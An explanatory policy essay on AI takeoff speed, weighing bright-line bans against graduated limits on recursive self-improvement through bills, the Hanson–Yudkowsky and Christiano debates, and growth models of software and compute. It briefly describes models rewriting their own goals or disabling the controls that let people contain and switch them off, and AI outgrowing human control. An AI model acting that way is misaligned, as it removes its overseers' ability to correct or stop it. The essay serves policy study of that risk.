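# Takeoff speed and the choice between banning and limiting AI self-improvement

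## What do takeoff speed, bright lines and graduated limits mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. No developer has reached that point, but the leading ones already give a growing share of their work to AI, and in late 2026 legislators are deciding what the law should allow. Broadly, they can forbid AI from building its successors, or permit it and limit how far or how fast it goes. Supporters of either option often argue from a forecast of takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI capabilities would rise from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect that rise to take months, others expect it to take years, and a third group expects nothing fast or large enough to call a takeoff.

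### Automated research and self-improvement

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide this work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Favaro and Clark report that Claude also matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that somebody else has specified, but remains well behind them in choosing goals.

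*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) puts more weight on that gap. It cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI models the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but not the papers themselves. The human researchers then graded the results. The models could build the experimental machinery, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is evidence about AI working alone, which recursive self-improvement requires. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory where people pick the questions and AI does nearly everything else.

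Companies can therefore automate much of AI development without making it recursive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls only this last case "full RSI" and says AI is not yet capable of it. A law against "self-improvement" has to define where on this spectrum the offence begins, because a careless definition could outlaw ordinary programming or leave almost everything legal.

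### Bright lines and graduated limits

A bright line is a rule that forbids a defined act regardless of current measurements. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill of this kind, the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill, as outlined in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, would outlaw recursively self-improving models, as well as any model that rewrites its own central goals or the controls that let people contain it and switch it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disable safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

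Khanna's ban could therefore be lifted, but only after the government had created the safeguards and the agency. A company could not get it lifted by showing that progress had been slow or that its latest model had passed a test.

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covers bills in the United States and Britain that target a kind of system instead of a process. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is running. The choice of target matters because human researchers could break a ban on superintelligence without any help from AI, while a ban on self-improvement would apply to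 a company whose models were still far from superhuman.

A graduated limit is a rule whose strictness is meant to change with measured capability, risk or safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes speed limits on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. A company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the idea promising but wants a longer wait. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international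 slowdown.

A graduated limit can also restrict quantity. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a state bill that would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The same week, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported a legislative package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, so California legislators had both a graduated limit and a temporary ban to consider.

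Either regime needs someone to settle hard cases. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A graduated limit also needs measurements, because officials cannot adjust the rule without them. When it announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, Rep. George Whitesides's office said that the US government has no reliable way to track how fast AI research capabilities inside the laboratories are accelerating. The bill, by Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan, would monitor those capabilities.

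### How to measure a takeoff

The classic definition of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual task that a person can, to superintelligence, which far surpasses people. Both endpoints are vague. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published in Planned Obsolescence, suggests a measure that outsiders could observe. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year.

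Cotra sketches how different camps expect AI progress to unfold. On a fast view, AI improves its own software until it becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then advances by centuries in months or even days. On a slow view, the feedback loop also depends on machines taking over the production of chips and everything else AI runs on. Progress is then more gradual, but it still makes the world unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

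In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson chose endpoints that suit a mathematical model. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. The answer depends on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles both its number of chips and the efficiency of its software, its effective compute quadruples.

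Davidson's model places AI systems on this one scale, so the length of a takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the better system needs and how quickly developers can add it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary of the model, reports that the gap between the two systems could be anywhere from tenfold to a billionfold, with the most weight around ten thousandfold. Effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research, and Davidson's best guess was that crossing the gap would take about three years. The size of the gap is the model's weak point, because Davidson estimated it from loose comparisons, such as the difference between one generation of language model and the next, and a gap at either end of the range would change the answer a great deal. Whether better software could drive the process without new chips is a separate mathematical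 question.

### Start date, speed and smoothness

Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which are forecasts of when some level of AI will arrive. A takeoff can start late and go quickly, or start soon and take longer. In Davidson's model, human-level AI arrives in about 2043 and superintelligence follows one to twelve months later. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away", and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Matching the best experts is a lower bar than superintelligence, yet Patel allows up to three years to reach it.

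Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a later start. For a legislator, though, the two forecasts matter for different reasons. The start date affects how soon a rule has to be in force, and the speed affects how long officials will have to revise it afterwards.

Smoothness is a third property. A takeoff is smooth, or continuous, if capabilities pass through every intermediate level. A smooth takeoff can happen at any speed. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height.

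Many writers have obscured this distinction for years by saying "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that the phrase would lead policymakers to think they had plenty of time. Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would more often finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI would help with AI research from early on and the gains would accumulate. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

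Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what is measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The growth rate stays the same, but the rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

### History of the debate

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not establish how fast this would happen. Each improvement makes the designer more capable, but the easy improvements run out first, and Good did not settle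 which effect is stronger.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI self-improvement would be in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the gains to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying this. His team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding within a few years and dispersed. Hanson explained that effective tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a small team of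 AI minds could escape this. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was recursion, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and that Engelbart's tools had left their users' minds much as they were. Hanson expected the change to take decades, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

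Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revived the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. (At the time, doubling took about 25 years.) Christiano's main reason was that a somewhat worse version of an invention usually comes first and is nearly as useful. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is great at it. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

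Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvers would come first, but thought their lead might be only a month. Small differences in a feedback loop can have very large effects. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies out if each neutron yields 0.999 more on average, but grows if it yields 1.001. Yudkowsky also doubted that economic statistics would give warning, since regulators could keep driverless cars off the roads until after a far more dangerous system existed. Christiano in effect asked Yudkowsky to name another measure, and said he would predict gradual change in that too.

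These exchanges took place when AI contributed little to AI research, and both sides relied on analogies with chimpanzees, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution, which people could choose to suit either conclusion. One observation from that period, described in the Astral Codex Ten account, still shapes policy. A gradual takeoff would be obvious before it became catastrophic, leaving time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board, while a sudden one would require everything to be ready in advance. The slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should invest in the capacity to steer government and corporate policy.

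That advice is about where to put effort, but many people go further and draw conclusions about what a law should contain. They reason that if takeoff will be fast, legislators must draw a bright line beforehand, and if it will be gradual, officials can tighten or loosen limits as they learn. Does a belief about takeoff speed justify a particular kind of rule, and what evidence should change that belief?

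## Can software progress alone produce a fast takeoff?

A takeoff within months would have to happen mostly in software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares how long software and hardware improvements take. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Introducing a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. People who expect a very fast takeoff therefore usually have in mind a software-only loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better software does more research, all on the same stock of chips. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data, the structure of the network and the tools around a finished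 model.

Good left open whether the designer's growing ability outweighs the growing difficulty of each further improvement. Economists have since put both effects into one equation, and much of the dispute about takeoff speed is now about that equation's parameters.

### The growth model

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy model in which one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write the 6 papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18, and progress keeps slowing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5.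 The first three doublings then take two months, one and a half months and a little over one month, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Doublings get faster if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slower if each needs more than twice as many.

The general version adapts a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* stand for software efficiency and *R* for research effort:

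growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *k* is a constant. While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* is the number of AI researchers those chips can run, which rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

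growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and the software improves exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research or *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In a period of steady growth, *r* also equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past growth, when people did the work, and ask what would happen if AI took over.

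Suppose AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency then takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 1.35 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 38 months |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 29 months |
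| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.63 | 16 months |

Two rows have the same *r* and different end dates, because *r* determines whether the loop speeds up and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. (Setting β at 1 with *r* at 1.5 would bring the end forward to about 20 months. But λ would then have to be 1.5, so that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled their progress, and these models normally cap λ at 1.)

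At the end of the series the equation gives infinite efficiency, which nobody expects. In the 38-month case, the first ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold and take 31 months. The next thirty multiply it by another billion and take less than seven months, and the fortieth takes about five hours. No developer could design, train and test a successor in five hours, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, though it may still describe the early doublings well. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compares this to physics, where an infinity in a model is a useful sign that some effect missing from the model has to take over earlier.

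A value of *r* above 1 is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff, because the length of the first doubling matters. Eth and Davidson give a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. With *r* at 1.07, λ at 1 and a first doubling of six months, software improves roughly fourfold in the first year, and the series of doublings takes more than eleven years to end. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" for the loop, borrowed from the study of epidemics: self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

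Eth and Davidson guess that once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency would at first double every month or two, compared with about every six months in early 2025. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions by the time AI can do all AI research. They also allow for a slower start, because the first capable systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

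### Estimates of the returns to software research

The best estimate in Eth and Davidson's collection is for computer vision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the falling cost of training image-recognition systems with the growing number of authors publishing in the field, and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

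Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. The data omit gains from fine-tuning and better tools around a model, and also omit most new capabilities. Eth and Davidson thought correcting for each omission might double *r*, which gave a best guess between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing, which it would not do in a software-only loop. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at 30% to 60%, provided that AI could do all AI research, hardware stayed constant and people did not intervene. The adjustments are as large as the estimates, so the data do little to determine the answer.

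A newer estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is based on how quickly the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen, since this cost determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The resulting *r* is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the worked example above, the loop dies out at the low end of that interval, while at the high end its series ends in about a year and a half. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates for chess, vision and language models, with central values between 0.83 and 1.89. Only one of them, for language models, has a range entirely above 1.

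Tadepalli's larger contribution is a second condition for the loop to sustain itself. In the model above, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The alternative model divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Making AI cheaper to run speeds up those tasks, but the tasks that still need people then limit overall progress. Extending AI to more tasks removes that limit but spreads the same chips over more work. The loop therefore sustains itself only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough.

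Tadepalli estimates the spread to new tasks from the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and finds returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Running costs are therefore more likely to be the constraint. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The loop sustained itself in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which is the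 subject of the main objection to a software-only takeoff.

### The compute bottleneck

AI research requires both thinking and running experiments. A software-only loop multiplies the thinking without adding chips to run experiments on. If experiments are indispensable, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research computing power, σ (sigma). It measures how far a laboratory shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power and the laboratory then uses 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, they are complements and the scarcer input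 limits how much research gets done.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how σ affects the growth model. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition still holds, and the loop speeds up when λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, labour's contribution counts only in proportion to its weight in research, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an *r* of 1.5 or even 3 would make no difference. The loop could then speed up only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and if it were true, human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

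To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded. In the simplest version, σ is 2.58, so computing power and labour are strong substitutes. The other version replaces computing power with the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its best model. Such experiments have become more expensive, because the best models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. In this version, σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

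The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong. The more optimistic result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

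The two versions differ in whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and abundant AI labour could remove bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Research could also move towards prompting and better tools, which need little computing power.

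The reply is that if efficiency gains go into larger and more capable models, researchers learn less about the new scale from experiments at the old one. In the version with large experiments, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the experiment and the final training run by the same factor, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson acknowledge a related worry. Past researchers may have found a new set of easy improvements each time computing power reached a new scale, and with a fixed supply of chips there would be no new scales.

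Cunningham and colleagues give this worry some empirical support. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that found past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training computing power to exploit them, so capabilities stall when the stock of chips stops growing. If this was even partly true of past progress, past efficiency gains overstate what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates of *r* are based on those gains, so they would be too high.

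Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work, which they test by multiplying the strengths of its links. On their rough figures, software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so the returns to research are about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a general index of AI capability that Epoch AI maintains. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Using staff reports at Anthropic, they estimate that the actual gain in research effort is 9% or less per point. That figure is an average over 16 points of progress, however, and they think recent points have added more than early ones.

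Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who worked on that paper together, summed up their view in a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They say that shortages of data, or of computing power for training or experiments, could stall an acceleration. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Their decision not to choose a side is a considered one, since Whitfill had by then spent a year on the bottleneck question.

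### Generation time

The growth model assumes that progress is continuous, with every small gain in software feeding immediately into research. In practice, gains arrive in steps, because an AI system has to produce an improvement and that improvement has to go into a successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a fixed date (a vertical asymptote on a graph).

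If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, say a week, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the system's ability on any given date is finite, however large the steps. Ord's example is a system that adds the square of its current ability in each round. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity at a definite date. In the stepwise version, the number of digits roughly doubles each round, so ability grows extremely fast but has no asymptote.

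An asymptote requires the trips to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Trips lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all be over within a year. Trips lasting one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit, so there is no asymptote. If the trips do shorten fast enough, even a modest fixed gain from each one is enough to produce an asymptote.

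Between ordinary exponential growth and growth towards an asymptote lies a class that the standard equation leaves out. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continues in that way. This is faster than any exponential, because the growth rate itself keeps rising, yet the measure is finite on every future date. In the growth model above, anything faster than exponential must end in an asymptote, but only because of the particular form of the equation. When Ord allows for generation time, growth without an asymptote becomes the normal kind of faster-than-exponential growth. (Readers who compare the papers should note that Ord uses *r* for the quantity 1 + λ − β.)

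Eth and Davidson had considered training time and thought it would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make the next run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the path from full automation to superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

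Their series satisfies Ord's condition only if generation times keep getting shorter forever, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the tools around a model can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, and their gains would soon run out if everything else stayed the same. Ord therefore sketches a takeoff in phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human research sustains, speeds up while AI shortens the loop, and settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter. Growth levels off when the possible improvements are nearly exhausted.

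This result rules out the most extreme forecasts, but takeoff could still be fast. If every generation took three months and improved effective compute tenfold, a year would bring a ten-thousandfold gain. That is about the middle of Davidson's range for the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, since each year would then bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. A law could also set a minimum generation time by requiring a wait between generations.

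### How far software could go, and what comes after

An accelerating loop also needs room for software to improve. Forethought estimates that software could become about twelve orders of magnitude more efficient before it reached physical limits, or the forty doublings in the worked example. The first AI to match top experts might take 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, while a person's learning up to adulthood takes perhaps 10^24, so AI would have to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to learn as efficiently as a person. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that software could then improve by another seven orders of magnitude. If capabilities kept rising with effective compute as they have so far, all twelve orders of magnitude would produce about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

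The estimate depends heavily on one comparison between brains and computers, and we can infer little from a physical limit about how close research could get to it in practice. As software approached any limit, *r* would fall towards zero. It could drop below 1 long before then, which would end the acceleration even if most of the possible improvements had not yet been made.

Forethought also points out that software is only one of three loops. AI could design better chips, which would add about six orders of magnitude, and AI and robots could build more chips, which would add another five using energy captured on Earth. Of the three types of intelligence explosion this allows, a software explosion uses only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion adds chip design, and a full-stack explosion also adds chip production. Each type starts more slowly than the one before because its delays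 are longer, but is more likely to accelerate eventually. Forethought's rough odds of acceleration are 50%, 75% and 90%, leaving aside wars, regulation and other human obstacles. The 90% figure is high mainly because robots could build more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above 1.

Going by Forethought's odds, takeoff would still come if the software loop failed to sustain itself, but more slowly. It would depend on factories and power supplies, and much of the supply chain is outside the United States, in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

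### Where the fast and gradual camps disagree

Both camps can use the same equation, and both accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree most sharply about how large experiments need to be. Those who think clever AI can learn most of what it needs from small tests treat labour and computing power as substitutes, which makes a self-improvement loop on fixed chips look possible. Those who think new ideas must be tested near full scale treat the two as complements and expect progress to keep pace with the supply of chips. The data from four companies cannot settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and experimental computing power and compare the results. They concede that this would be expensive, and propose surveying research managers as a cheaper alternative.

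The camps also differ on how evenly AI will improve the research process. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Once the parts that AI improves need few resources, the parts it cannot improve use most of the resources, and the burst of rapid growth ends. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff assume that AI will improve those remaining parts before then, including the choice of research directions, which people still do better.

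Most of these models measure efficiency, so they also rest on an assumption about what the loop produces. Ord describes the result as an explosion of labour, which may differ from an explosion of intelligence. Cheap copies of an AI could greatly improve AI research, mathematics and programming while work that is hard to check improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might be serious enough for anyone worried about AI that outgrows human control, though someone who defines takeoff by its effects on the whole economy might see it as gradual progress.

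Forethought describes a mixed outcome that neither camp usually pictures. Software improves very quickly until it has gained about a thousandfold, then slows down, and further progress depends on slower growth driven by chips. Even that short burst would cover three of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's central estimate of the gap.

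## Why does expecting a fast loop favour an early ban?

Researchers have not settled whether software alone can produce a fast takeoff, but legislators still have to decide what the law should be if it can. Many people who take the possibility seriously want governments to forbid AI self-improvement before it begins. They argue that a fast loop could be over before a government had finished responding.

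Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes this case in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Safety measures that would work in a slow takeoff might become obsolete if an explosion began at an unpredictable threshold, which developers could cross without realising it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that AI would take less than a year to go from human level at AI research to vastly superhuman.

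Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), a Chinese newspaper commentary, compares the way governments usually handle risk to raising a dam as the water rises. This works only if the danger becomes visible gradually. Self-improving AI could bring danger faster than people can respond, and automation would also make people worse at noticing the danger.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

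1. Governments take time to make rules.
2. A fast loop does most of its work within that time.
3. The harm may be irreversible, so a government could not repair it afterwards.
4. The best evidence about the loop arrives late and sits inside the companies.
5. The rule must therefore exist before the loop starts, and officials must be able to apply it without a fresh judgement about how dangerous the loop has become.

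The first three premises are reasons to have a rule early, and the fourth bears on its form. If officials will lack good evidence when they need it, a rule that waits for their assessment may take effect too late or never. A bright line avoids this because the assessment happens once, when legislators write the rule.

### How far a loop gets before a law takes effect

Suppose software efficiency is doubling every six months when legislators start work, and their rule takes effect 18 months later. If growth stays steady, software completes three doublings in that time and becomes eight times as efficient. Now suppose each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 4.3, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so about six of them fit into the same 18 months. (In the growth model, this is an *r* of 2 with λ at 1.)

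| Months until the rule takes effect | Doublings, steady growth | Doublings, accelerating loop | Efficiency gain, steady growth | Efficiency gain, accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2× | 2× |
| 12 | 2 | 2.6 | 4× | 6× |
| 18 | 3 | 6 | 8× | 60× |
| 20 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 10× | 1,000× |

A government that could act within a year would face much the same situation whether growth was accelerating or steady. The second premise therefore depends on how long the government takes to act, and depends on it heavily once that lag exceeds a year. If the lag grows from 18 to 20 months, the accelerating loop goes through about four more doublings, while steady growth adds only a third of a doubling.

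Davidson's central estimate of the gap that a takeoff has to cross was ten-thousandfold, or about 13 doublings. When the rule takes effect at 18 months, the accelerating loop has completed six of them, which is less than halfway, but it would need only another two and a half months for the rest. The law would therefore be just in time, and a delay of three more months would make it too late.

The example also uses a high value of *r*, at the top of Eth and Davidson's range. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, the loop would complete just over three doublings in 18 months, which is hardly different from steady growth. The starting pace matters at least as much. If the first doubling took two months, the slower end of Eth and Davidson's guess, and later ones shrank as before, the series would end within seven months, too soon for any ordinary legislative process. But steady doublings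 every two months would also be too fast, since nine doublings in 18 months would multiply efficiency about five hundredfold. The second premise therefore requires a loop that is fast compared with the law, but not necessarily one that accelerates.

This makes it easy to overstate how many experts accept the premise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of machine learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey defined an explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in less than five years. A researcher who expected the change to take four years could be among the 53% and still think that a law that takes 18 months would arrive in time.

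On the first premise, the history of international rule-making suggests that 18 months is optimistic. According to the timeline in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI in 2017, but member states did not agree on the mandate for a system of AI governance until 2024. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt".

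In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). A year later, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still urging countries to agree on such limits, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

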